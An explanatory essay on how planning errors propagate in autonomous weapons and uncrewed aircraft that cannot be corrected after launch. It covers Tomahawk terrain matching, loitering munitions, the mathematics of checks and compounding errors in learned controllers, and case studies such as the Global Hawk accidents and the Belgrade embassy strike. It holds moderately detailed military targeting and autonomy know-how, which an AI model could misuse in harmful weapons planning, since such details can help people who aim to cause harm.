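# Planning errors in autonomous military missions that people cannot correct after launch

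## What does it mean for people to decide only at the planning stage?

Many military machines receive all their human instructions before release. Cruise missiles, sea mines, surveillance aircraft on stored routes and drones that hunt for their own targets carry very different amounts of computing power, but people can release any of them with no means of seeing or changing what it does afterward. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces the first mass-produced American example to May 1943, when the air-dropped "Fido" torpedo began using underwater microphones to find German submarines and steer into them. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that listened for submarines and released a torpedo to attack one. Neither weapon contained anything that people would now call artificial intelligence.

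The mission plan is everything people give an autonomous machine before launch: the route, the target or type of target, the limits, the timing, and what to do if something goes wrong. A mission is out of contact while people can neither observe nor correct it. During that time, the plan has to replace any judgement a person might otherwise have made on the spot. This raises the questions of how a planning error carries through to the outcome and how being separated from that outcome affects the people who made the decisions. They may be hours and hundreds of miles away from it, and may never learn much about it.

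Most public argument concerns a narrower class, autonomous weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds no agreed definition of these systems in international forums, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes similar disagreement around the Pentagon's own policy. The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at one building falls outside this definition because a person picked the building. But after launch, an older Tomahawk is as far beyond correction as any weapon that meets the definition.

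### One mission from start to finish

Suppose a commander wants aircraft to cross an enemy coast on a certain night, but radars there guide anti-aircraft missiles. The commander's staff choose a loitering weapon, which circles over an area until its sensors find something to hit. The example is invented, but the order of its steps follows NATO's targeting doctrine as Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal scholar, describes it in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (NATO, 2015).

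| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The commander asks for a safe air corridor for one night | People |
| Choice of target | Analysts identify the radars, check that an attack is lawful, and rank them | People |
| Weapon | Staff match an available weapon to the targets | People |
| Route | Planners draw a path around mountains and air defences | People, with planning software |
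| Limits | Planners set the search area, the search time and the signals that count as a target | People |
| Fallback behaviour | Planners settle what the weapon does if it finds nothing | People |
| Approval | A commander accepts the plan | People |
| Launch | A crew loads the plan and fires | People, for the last time |
| Transit | The weapon flies the route and corrects its drift | Machine |
| Search | The weapon compares signals with its stored description of a radar | Machine |
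| Attack | The weapon dives on a match | Machine |
| Assessment | Analysts look for evidence of what happened | People |

People do a lot of work on an attack, nearly all of it before launch. Before a target goes forward for attack, NATO staff are supposed to confirm that it serves the commander's goals, that international law and the rules of engagement allow the attack, and that the intelligence behind it is accurate and credible. The unit assigned the attack then repeats much of this in more detail, including the daily habits of nearby civilians and how fragments will spread. Roorda's chapter describes doctrine, which is how staffs ought to work, and does not measure how often the checks catch a mistake.

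Roorda argues that every attack has a last moment at which people can still influence its violent effects, and that this moment varies between attacks. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a platform sent to find and shoot tanks in a given area, it comes when the platform sets off, even if it fires much later. Whoever lets that moment pass needs to know the present situation, the weapon's likely behaviour, the quality of the intelligence and the applicable orders and law. They also need to forecast how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect, and the longer the mission runs, the more their decision depends on that forecast.

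### What goes into the plan

The Tomahawk gives the most detailed public picture. FAS's *Cruise Missile Support Activity (CMSA)*, a 1997 page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how planners at two American headquarters prepared missions for the Block II version. Weapons that search for their targets need further entries, which Work describes. Taken together, a plan can contain:

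- a route from a fixed starting point to the target, within the missile's range and clear of steep terrain and heavy air defences;
- navigation data, which for the Tomahawk meant elevation maps of ground along the way and pictures of particular scenes;
- aim points, meaning the exact spots on the target whose destruction should have the desired effect;
- the final manoeuvre and the number of missiles;
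- for a weapon that searches, a target profile, which is the stored description of the kind of object it may attack;
- the bounds of the search in area and time;
- fallback behaviour for lost links, lost navigation or an empty search area.

Some of these entries go out of date. The contrast of a ground scene changes between day and night and from season to season, so the Tomahawk's pictures had to suit the conditions at the time of the strike. The search bounds depend on assumptions about how the target moves. The Tomahawk's anti-ship version, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, searched an area based on how far the target ship could have sailed at top speed since launch.

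Planning a Block II Tomahawk mission took 24 to 80 hours once the maps and pictures were available. Navy officials cited by FAS said new software then cut that time by 90 percent, with potentially fewer human errors. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* reports that planning time fell from 80 hours to one with the Block IV missile of 2004. A plan made in an hour uses fresher information but leaves much less time for someone to notice a wrong number. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Peraton for mission planning and precise targeting system* describes how a single system, the Theater Mission Planning Center, now handles route planning, targeting and the distribution of missions to ships and submarines.

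Fallback behaviour can matter as much as the choice of target. In the opening chapter of the Williams and Scharre volume, Paul Scharre lists the options for an armed aircraft that has lost its link. It could return home, continue with surveillance only, strike fixed targets that people authorised earlier, or hunt for moving ones. It might or might not fire back if attacked. People have to choose among these options in advance, for a situation they have not seen.

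### Planning errors and execution errors

A planning error is a mistake in the mission plan, or in the data and assumptions it rests on, that exists before launch. An execution error is a departure from the plan during the mission, such as navigation drift or a failed part. The Tomahawk missile's guidance can correct navigation drift but not a planning error. Its inertial navigator estimates position from the missile's own motion, and the estimate slowly drifts. The missile therefore measures the terrain below, compares the profile with a stored map to calculate its actual position, and makes the course corrections needed to regain the preplanned route (U.S. Naval Institute, 1992). If the plan has the wrong building as its target, the same corrections guide the missile to that building.

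Better engineering has reduced misses far more than mistakes in choosing the aim point. Half the bombs that American aircraft dropped over Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the intended target, by Work's figures, while modern guided weapons miss by tens of feet or less on average. As misses shrink, the result of a strike depends more on whether somebody chose the right aim point.

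Official lists of causes do not separate planning errors from other faults. The 2012 version of the US directive, which FAS summarised when it came out, listed human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors together. A coding error in a navigation computer exists before launch, but it is a fault in the machine, and the plan may be sound. A target profile so broad that it also fits a civilian transmitter is a planning error, even though nothing visibly goes wrong until the attack. Misidentification is harder to classify, because the same strike can result from a bad profile or from a sensor error with a good profile.

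### Four degrees of delegation

A Tomahawk missile sent to fixed coordinates leaves the fewest decisions for after launch. People have already chosen the target, the path and the aim point, and the missile only has to get there. Operators could not redirect models earlier than Block IV in flight. Block IV added a two-way satellite link that lets operators send the missile to any of 15 stored alternate targets or to any GPS coordinates, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, the US Navy's page on the weapon. It can also circle over an area and send back pictures of the damage, which earlier models could not do.

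An aircraft on a pre-programmed route has more to handle, since it must take off, fly for hours, respond to faults and land. For the US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance aircraft, planners load the route and the responses to faults before the flight, and operators on the ground can send changes while the communications link is working. Scharre wrote that by 2015 even hobby drones costing under $1,000 could take off, follow a stored route and land unaided, and that they had more autonomy than the armed MQ-9 Reaper.

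People send the Israeli Harpy to search a wide area for enemy radars without choosing an individual target, and it flies into one that meets its target parameters. Turkey, South Korea, China and India have all bought it. The original Harpy is a fire-and-forget weapon, so once the crew launches it, they cannot influence which radar it hits. Work draws the boundary of the autonomous class here, based on the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it.

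Russia's V2U attack drone goes furthest, because it uses a camera to look for targets. Ukrainian military intelligence, which examined recovered examples in 2025, described onboard software that searches for and selects targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, which it defines as a machine taking a goal, planning its own route, finding the target and choosing how to strike. Both statements can be true if people still decide some of those things for the V2U, which seems likely. People need a working communications link to redirect such a drone, which is built to finish its mission without one.

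Delegating more to a system does not always mean having less contact with it. Of the four systems, the Block IV Tomahawk has the simplest task and the best-documented means of redirection. CAPTOR, which used 1970s electronics, found a target submarine on its own, with nobody monitoring it.

### Why people give up contact

Jamming, terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth can each cut the link between an operator and an uncrewed system. CSIS observes that most of today's uncrewed systems then fall out of the sky or drift off course. Links also fail under water, because seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance.

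In other cases people give up contact on purpose. A transmission can reveal a submarine or a stealthy aircraft, so its users may prefer silence. A link also costs money and gives the enemy something to attack. Work describes LOCAAS, an American weapon that could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Defence officials worried that it would strike the wrong thing, and that the risk would grow with the length or area of the search. A data link would have allowed the weapon to request human input, but it would also have added cost and new weaknesses. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

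Weapons can also be too fast or too numerous for people to supervise, even when the communications link works perfectly. The CBU-105, a bomb that the United States used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition selects a vehicle within seconds. Work calculates that supervising them all would take 40 operators. Even slower weapons strain staffing. In Ukraine, which uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, a single small attack drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS.

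Contact can also come and go within one flight. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) notes that a system's degree of autonomy may vary over time as it moves in and out of contact with its operators. While its satellite link is jammed, a Block IV Tomahawk is in the same position as the models that never had one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Arguments about human control usually rely on three labels, which Scharre defines in the Williams and Scharre volume. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as with the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems in their automatic modes. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

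These labels describe what a person can do while the machine is running, but not when anybody decided what it should do. An older Tomahawk in flight and a CAPTOR mine on station both count as "out of the loop". Yet planners chose the Tomahawk's aim point individually, perhaps a few days earlier. Nobody chose the particular submarine that the mine attacks, and the decision to lay the mine could be months old when it releases its torpedo. Even an operator who is "in the loop", approving strikes one by one from a prepared list, may be confirming a judgement that an analyst made long before, from data that nobody has looked at since.

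Roorda objects to the phrase "out of the loop" because it defines the loop too narrowly around the weapon. People set the goals, choose the targets and decide when and where to use the system, so a sensible definition of the loop includes them. This seems right as an account of where the decisions are made. It also means that a mistake in those decisions is already part of the weapon's plan at launch, and a planner who notices it an hour later may have no way to send a correction.

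## How does a planning error get through to the result?

Once a mission is out of contact, the only corrections come from the machine's own feedback loop. *Guidance and Navigation in the Global Engagement Department* (Riedel, Hall and colleagues, 2010), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that worked on the Tomahawk's guidance, describes the loop's parts. Navigation works out where the vehicle is, guidance works out a path from there to the aim point, and control moves the fins or rudder to keep the vehicle on that path despite wind and other disturbances. The aim point comes from outside the loop, and nothing inside the loop checks it against what people wanted to hit.

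Feedback reduces the difference between the vehicle's position and its planned position. If the plan is wrong, a vehicle that follows it perfectly has no difference to correct, so the error gets through to the result.

### Drift and a wrong coordinate

An inertial navigator drifts because small errors in its motion measurements add up. The defence website Military Machine puts the drift of a high-quality military system at 0.5 to 1.0 nautical miles per hour of flight. The technology magazine PCQuest gives 900 metres (about 0.5 nautical miles) per hour for the Tomahawk during its development. Neither source is first-hand, but their figures agree well enough for an illustration.

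Without correction, a missile whose navigation drifts by one nautical mile an hour could miss by about two nautical miles after a two-hour flight. Terrain matching removes most of that error. After each match, software called a Kalman filter corrects the position estimate. It also estimates the instruments' errors, which improves navigation after the match.

Now suppose that a planner has also entered a coordinate half a nautical mile from the intended building. The total miss has two parts:

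miss = (impact point − planned aim point) + (planned aim point − intended target)

Feedback from terrain matching shrinks the first bracket from two nautical miles to perhaps tens of feet but leaves the second at half a nautical mile. The missile therefore reliably hits the wrong point, whereas a drifting missile would have come down somewhere in the area, conceivably on the intended building.

The stored maps are part of the plan too, so a mistake in a map can cause the correction to introduce an error. Each map ties a piece of terrain to a reference grid. If someone places the map 300 metres too far east, a perfect match gives a position 300 metres too far east, and the missile steers west to compensate.

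The Tomahawk has a safeguard against false matches called voting. Its terrain system compares position fixes from several maps and accepts an update only if two agree. Its early scene-matching camera took pictures in sets of three, and at least two of the resulting positions had to fit the missile's known velocity. Two chance errors are unlikely to agree, but a misplaced scene map shifts all three positions by the same amount, so they still agree. A satellite fix could expose the mistake because it does not depend on the map.

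Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a failure as a loss of effective control, in which a system no longer behaves as its operator intended. By that definition, a precise hit on the wrong building is a failure even if every part of the missile worked. Scharre writes that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", and gives the example of an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m. Control over such a system depends on the operator's ability to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does. If people cannot contact the system after launch, they cannot correct it, so they have to predict its behavior before launch.

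### What could the machine's own sensors reveal?

Only some planning errors leave traces that a sensor could detect during the mission. The table sorts planning errors into five classes, with examples from the invented radar-hunting mission in the previous section.

| Class | Example | What onboard sensors could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Analysts plot the radar on the wrong hill | A mismatch, if the plan also holds an independent description of the right hill |
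| Wrong parameter | A planner enters a search radius of 50 miles instead of 5 | A value that the fuel supply rules out; a plausible wrong value looks normal |
| Badly specified goal | The target profile covers every transmitter in a frequency band, but the commander wanted only radars that guide missiles | Nothing, because the wrong transmitter is a good match |
| False assumption | Planners assume that enemy radars will be transmitting that night | The silence, if the plan lists the assumption as something to check |
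| Missing contingency | The plan has no instruction for a radar that switches off during the dive | The event itself, but no response to it |

A description of the target that is independent of the planned coordinate is hard to obtain. If analysts cut the reference picture from a photograph at the wrong coordinate, the picture will show the wrong building, and the image from the missile's camera will match it.

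A real example of a risky parameter is the fixed threshold that planners had to choose for scene matching in Block II Tomahawk missions. Irani and Christ describe it in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, a 1994 article from the same laboratory. The threshold set how closely a picture from the missile had to match the map before the computer kept that position as a candidate. The computer could store only a few candidates and lost any others once its memory for them was full. A threshold that was too low could therefore fill the memory with weak matches before the right one came up, while one that was too high could reject the right match. The missile might detect that it had no usable fix, but it could not trace the problem to the planner's threshold. The next version, Block IIA, added up the matches from successive pictures and did not need this threshold, so planners could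 no longer set it wrongly.

Scene matching also assumes that the ground still looks as it did in the reconnaissance photograph. Irani and Christ note that these photographs are generally weeks or months old by the time the missile takes its own pictures. Analysts therefore forecast the periods in which a map will work. A mistake in this forecast can be detected in flight, because a scene that has changed too much is unlikely to give a consistent position. But scene matching checks only what the missile needs for navigation. If a warehouse has become a shelter since the photograph was taken, its roof may look exactly the same, and the match would not reveal the change.

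Missing contingencies often involve conditions that everybody knows about. Scharre describes the first Pacific deployment of the F-22, a crewed fighter, when eight aircraft crossed the International Date Line and all their onboard computers shut down. Testers knew about the line but had not identified what the software would do when the aircraft crossed it. This was a software fault, not a planning error, but a gap in a mission plan can arise in the same way when planners know about a condition and never work out its effect on the machine.

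A badly specified goal is the hardest of the five to detect from on board, because the sensor measures how well an object fits the target profile, and an object that people never meant to attack can fit it perfectly. This differs from a false alarm, in which the system wrongly matches an object that does not fit the profile.

### How many errors get past the checks before launch?

Staff check a plan before anyone launches the weapon, so an error has to survive those checks first. Let p be the probability that a plan contains a serious error, d the probability that one check catches it, and n the number of independent checks. The probability that a plan goes out with an uncaught error is then

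p(1 − d)^n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of plans contain an error and each check catches 70 percent of errors. With three independent checks, 0.02 × 0.3³ = 0.00054 of plans go out with an error, or about one in 1,850. If all three checkers consult the same database, they may all miss the same errors and catch no more than a single check would. In that case, 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 of plans go out with an error, or about one in 167, which is about eleven times as many.

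Most real arrangements probably fall in between. Suppose that a tenth of the errors are in the shared database, where none of the checkers would find them, and that the checks are independent for the rest. About 0.0025 of plans then still contain an error after the checks. A fourth check of the same kind lowers this only to 0.0021, and further checks of that kind cannot bring it below 0.002. If the fourth check instead uses a separate source and catches 70 percent of all errors, including those in the database, the figure falls to about 0.00075. A checker's source of information can therefore matter more than the number of checkers.

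The formula is probably too optimistic even for independent checks. It assumes every error is equally easy to find, but errors that survive one check tend to be the subtle ones, so the next check is likely to catch a smaller share. It also ignores that reviewers may look less hard when they know others will look too.

### How quickly does a correct plan go out of date?

A plan can be right when people make it and wrong when the machine carries it out, because the world has changed in between. Such a plan is a stale plan. If a fact changes at an average rate of λ times per hour, the chance that it still holds after T hours is

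e^(−λT)

A fact used in planning can go out of date from the moment someone last observed it, which may be long before launch. According to Defense Industry Daily, planning a Tomahawk mission took 80 hours before Block IV arrived and one hour afterward. If, for example, a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for ten days on average, the chance that it is still there is 72 percent after 80 hours and 99.6 percent after one hour. Faster planning therefore helps greatly against a target that moves.

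For a bunker, the slow plan can be better. If the bunker's use changes once in ten years on average, the chance of a change during 80 hours of planning is only about 0.0009. If planning in one hour lowered each check's success rate from 70 to 50 percent, the share of plans that are wrong and pass all three independent checks would rise from 0.00054 to 0.0025. Counting both missed errors and changes in use, the hurried plan would be wrong about 0.0025 of the time and the slow plan about 0.0015. For the launcher, the hurried plan is still far better, even with the weaker checks.

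A plan depends on many facts, and if they change independently, their rates of change add up. If ten facts each change once in 300 days on average, then one of the ten changes every 30 days on average. The chance that all ten still hold after a week is 79 percent.

The formula assumes a constant rate of change, but some facts change on a timetable. A school that is empty at three in the morning will be full at nine. Planners who know the timetable should use it, because an average rate would hide the danger.

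### How fast does the search area grow?

A ship's last known position goes out of date within minutes, but planners can calculate how far the ship could have moved. After T hours, a ship with a top speed of v knots can be anywhere within vT nautical miles of that position, which is an area of π(vT)². At 20 knots, doubling the delay from 30 to 60 minutes quadruples the area from 314 to 1,257 square nautical miles.

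As the circle grows, it contains more ships that are not the target. If there is one such ship for every 100 square nautical miles, the circle contains about three of them after half an hour and about thirteen after an hour.

The circle also keeps growing during the search. A missile flying at 400 knots with a sensor that covers a strip ten nautical miles wide would search 4,000 square nautical miles an hour. If the ship's last known position is 30 minutes old when the search begins, the missile can cover an area equal to the growing circle in about seven minutes. If the position is more than about 48 minutes old, the missile can never cover that much area. This calculation assumes that the ship does not move into water the missile has already searched.

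Planners can shrink the search area by making assumptions. If they assume that the ship will stay within 45 degrees of its present course, they need to search only a quarter of the circle. But if the ship turns around, it will be outside the search area, and any ship inside that area will be the wrong one.

### When do a learned controller's errors grow?

The error from a wrong coordinate stays the same size throughout the flight, and inertial drift grows at a roughly known rate. Errors in learned controllers can grow much faster. A learned controller is software trained on examples to choose actions based on sensor data. In imitation learning, the examples are recordings of an expert doing the task. The controller's small mistakes during a mission are execution errors, but anyone who approves the mission assumes that they will stay small throughout, and that assumption is part of the plan.

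*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how one mistake by a controller trained to imitate an expert can lead to more. Standard training methods assume that the controller will meet the same kinds of situation in use as in training, but its own actions affect what it observes next. A mistake can lead to a situation that the expert never got into, where the controller has no examples to go by and is more likely to make another. The paper derives an upper limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

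*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a controller that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. At each step the controller has a chance ε of going off course, and in the worst case every step after that, up to T of them, also goes wrong. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is 10 mistakes, whereas the average would be 0.1 if no mistake led to another. A mission cannot contain more mistakes than steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε. With ε = 0.001, the two are equal at 1,000 steps.

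Losses grow this fast in some tasks, so no tighter limit can hold for all tasks. The limit is a worst case and does not predict how an ordinary flight will go.

Ross and colleagues give a milder limit, uTε, in which u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, u is small and the total grows only in proportion to the mission's length. This limit holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations that the controller itself gets into. Their training method, DAgger, therefore has the controller perform the task, collects the expert's actions for the situations it reached, and adds them to the training data. Because the expert does this work before deployment, the method suits a machine that will later be out of contact, as long as the training situations resemble those of the mission.

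Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that quadratic growth is avoidable even when no expert is available to give corrections. The older analysis scored a controller by counting its wrong actions. Foster and colleagues analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a controller more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. This limits the chance that controller and expert disagree anywhere in a complete run, so the error does not pick up an extra factor of T. If the total score for a task lies between 0 and R, the shortfall is at most proportional to

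R × log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate controllers that the training chooses from. The length of the task does not appear. If every step is worth up to one point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the controllers' shortfall, which Foster and colleagues measured on a scale that did not depend on length.

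The result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the candidates include a controller that matches the expert, and the controller shares parameters across all steps. The quadratic growth can return if each step has separate parameters. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length.

The theorem also assumes that the mission takes place in the same environment as the demonstrations, but an enemy has good reason to change that environment. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to environments that differ arbitrarily from the training environment by letting the controller stop.

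*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that the 2010 and 2024 results both require a controller to reproduce the expert's exact action with high probability. A controller can do this when the action is a chess move or a word, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learned angle will almost always be slightly off. The paper proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the vehicle settles down after a disturbance both on its own and under the expert's control.

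The proof uses two possible vehicles that the learner cannot tell apart from the recordings. Each is stable if left alone, but the expert's way of controlling one would destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands at all gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned controller tested. The theorem applies to controllers that respond smoothly to the present state alone, with at most a simple form of randomness. Some popular designs fall outside it, and sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent the problem.

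A machine that plans its own actions may use a learned model to predict what each plan would lead to, feeding each prediction into the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that small errors in single predictions can grow very quickly over a long sequence. It also warns of model exploitation, in which planning exploits errors in the model. Software that picks the plan with the best predicted result will tend to pick plans whose predictions are too favourable. A machine can therefore make a new planning error hours after people have approved the mission.

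### When do errors die out?

Errors shrink toward zero when the system corrects back toward its intended path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses a precise version of this idea called incremental stability. After t steps, the effect of a single disturbance is at most Cρ^t times its original size, where C is a constant and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, at most 35 percent of the disturbance is left after ten steps and 12 percent after twenty. A disturbance that grows by 10 percent at every step is 117 times its original size after fifty steps.

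Zhang and colleagues point out that robot arms often have this stability because a fast low-level controller holds the arm to the commanded position. An aircraft's autopilot similarly makes the effect of a gust fade, but it does not correct a wrong coordinate, which remains in the commands at every step.

They also found that checking the surroundings more often can make errors worse, because a flawed controller keeps reacting to its own mistakes. In action chunking, a controller commits to several actions before it uses a new observation. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the vehicle is stable without feedback. For other vehicles, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so the recordings also show how to recover.

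Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, agree that chunking reduces compounding errors but attribute most of its benefit to acting on older observations. On 90 simulated tasks, controllers that chose each action from an observation several steps old did as well as chunked ones or better. An older observation contains less of the controller's own recent error. The human demonstrators also seem to have acted with a delay, since what they had seen ten steps earlier best predicted their actions.

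These theorems cover stable systems. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested whether systems are stable in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. At thousands of points in each task, Goyal added a small error to one action and tracked whether its effect grew or shrank while the arm carried out the rest of its planned actions. Over 24 steps, the error clearly shrank in 0 to 5.5 percent of cases, depending on the task and the source of the actions, and clearly grew in 3 to 31 percent. The remaining cases showed no clear change. Over only the first eight steps, the error clearly grew in 40 to 85 percent of cases. Most of the growth came early and then levelled off, so the errors did not keep growing exponentially, but they seldom went away.

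Goyal then had the controller choose a new action at every step after the error. This often stopped the error from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. Most of these controllers had learned only from expert demonstrations, with no training in recovery, and Goyal suggests also training them on disturbed situations. The percentages come from robot arms and are weak evidence about drones or missiles. The test would work for any vehicle with a good simulator, and people can run it before launch.

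## What has happened when the plan contained wrong data?

Two aircraft accidents and two attacks on the wrong building show how wrong or missing information in a mission plan carries through to the mission's result. The accidents, in 1999 and 2018, involved the Global Hawk surveillance aircraft and caused financial losses but no deaths. The attacks hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab in 2026. In both attacks, the weapons went to coordinates that people had supplied, and no machine selected its own target.

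The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others. US Air Force boards investigated both aircraft accidents. The official explanation for Belgrade comes from the CIA, which made the mistake. The Pentagon has not released its investigation of Minab, so most public information about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

### A taxi speed of 155 knots

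On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California and stopped. It then accelerated, veered off the runway and ended up in the desert with its nose buried in the sand. The aircraft was following a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots (about 178 miles per hour), according to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*.

The command was in a part of the plan that the aircraft would not normally have used. According to *Innovative Development*, a study of the programme by the research organisation RAND, operators cut the mission short because of a temperature problem in the electronics bay. Their command to return early put the aircraft into contingency mode, in which it follows stored instructions for a disrupted flight. Heavy air traffic at Edwards then forced it onto a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. The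 landing went well, but nobody had validated the taxi commands, which made the aircraft accelerate and turn right, as it would after takeoff.

That detail suggests how the error could have gone unnoticed. A speed of 155 knots is normal for an aircraft that has just taken off, and it was wrong only because the plan used it as a taxi speed. A limit on taxi speed would have caught the error, but a check on whether the aircraft could fly at 155 knots would not have.

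It is less clear who or what put the wrong speed in the plan. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, cites the Air Force's accident board and attributes the accident to a software glitch, whereas *Innovative Development* calls it a mission planning failure. They could both be right if planning software on the ground produced the speed and the planners did not notice. Either way, it was a planning error, because the wrong speed was in the plan before takeoff.

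The planners were under heavy strain. Preparing one mission took weeks or months, and the Air Force planning system they had to use was not designed for long flights with hundreds of waypoints, the stored positions that make up a route. Staff worked on five or more planning exercises at a time. The test squadron that sometimes supplied half the planning capacity said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown. When the contractors bid for an earlier phase of the programme, they knew the planning system would need much more money for sustained use, but the programme chose to put off the expense.

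Earlier flights are a poor test of such a plan because each one uses only a few of its branches. If one flight in 50 used a particular contingency branch (an invented rate), there would be a 45 percent chance (0.98^40) that 40 flights would pass without using it. The accident happened on the programme's 41st flight. Planners also prepared new commands for new missions, so a branch that had worked before could contain a new mistake.

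The Air Force put the damage at $5.3 million. The accident stopped flight testing until March 2000 and destroyed one of the programme's camera systems. The programme had already lost another in a crash in March 1999, so its demonstrations produced no representative images from such cameras. Managers changed the validation procedures, and the Air Force's flight test centre took over responsibility for testing from the contractor. Some participants thought the centre might have prevented the accident, because it would have worked more slowly and with more structure.

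People could have made a later check fairly easily, because the aircraft was standing on a runway at its home base with operators on duty. If it had been required to wait for an operator's command before taxiing, they would have had a chance to look at the next speed in the plan. But the designers had meant the aircraft to be fully autonomous, and one operator said they expected people to use it like a "wind-up toy".

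### An engine failure with one place to land

The second Global Hawk accident began with an execution error. On 26 June 2018 an aircraft was flying from the United States to the Middle East when an oil line in its engine cracked. Fault codes appeared 11 hours and 49 minutes into the flight, and the engine stopped 26 minutes later. The pilot, on the ground, turned the aircraft toward the naval station at Rota in Spain. It glided for almost an hour before the pilot concluded that it would not reach Rota and ditched it in the sea.

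Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash* summarises the accident board's findings. The plan's data was correct but incomplete. Three airfields in Portugal were closer than Rota, and the board found that the pilot could have used any of them if the plan had contained waypoints for it. The waypoints were missing because nobody had added the airfields to the list of available ones, which the board described as administrative issues.

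This omission left the pilot with only two choices, to head for Rota or to ditch, even though the pilot could still send commands to the aircraft. Planners code a Global Hawk's waypoints weeks before a flight. The aircraft follows "stitched" waypoints automatically, and the pilot can select "unstitched" ones by hand, for instance to divert. An airfield with neither kind requires a manual landing, which the Air Force did not teach Global Hawk pilots.

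The unit had approved the plan. The board also found that the wing's commander had asked in 2015 for complete communications coverage on such flights, but that flights had since gone ahead with known gaps that staff considered acceptable. Global Hawks had flown 295,000 hours with what the board called "near flawless performance", and the board thought this record had made the unit overconfident. An airfield missing from the list does no harm unless the engine fails, so a long run of good flights is almost no evidence that the list is complete.

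The aircraft and its sensors cost $98.83 million, nearly 19 times the damage in the 1999 accident. Recovering the wreckage took ships, aircraft and hired submarines more than a month. No check after the engine failure could have helped much, because the missing waypoints would have needed preparation. Someone could have found the gap before the flight by asking, for each stretch of the route, where the aircraft would land if its engine stopped.

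### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, on the night of 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 other people. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 metres away. The bomber had a crew, and the bombs were autonomous only in steering themselves to stored coordinates.

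In July 1999, CIA director George Tenet explained to a US House committee how the United States had mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had proposed the target and had its correct street address, but guided bombs need coordinates. In April, staff looked for the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of the maps marked the intended building or showed the embassy at its current location. An officer estimated the building's position from addresses on nearby streets, using a technique soldiers learn for finding approximate locations. The estimated position was that of the embassy. Tenet told the committee that the technique was unsuitable for aiming precision weapons.

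Staff then checked the location against several databases of places they must not attack. This check should have exposed the mistake, but China had moved its embassy in 1996 and the databases still listed the old address in another part of the city. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had passed its location on to the people who kept the targeting databases. Nothing in the satellite pictures showed that the building was an embassy.

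Two separate errors therefore had to coincide, a new mistake about where the procurement agency was and a three-year-old database entry that gave the wrong location for the embassy. Correcting either one would probably have saved the embassy. Later military reviewers relied on the same databases, so their agreement added little assurance.

One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues informally before the strike, but no one who heard these doubts stopped it. The bomber's crew could still have held back the bombs, but everything in their target folder was consistent, and they had no information of their own about the building.

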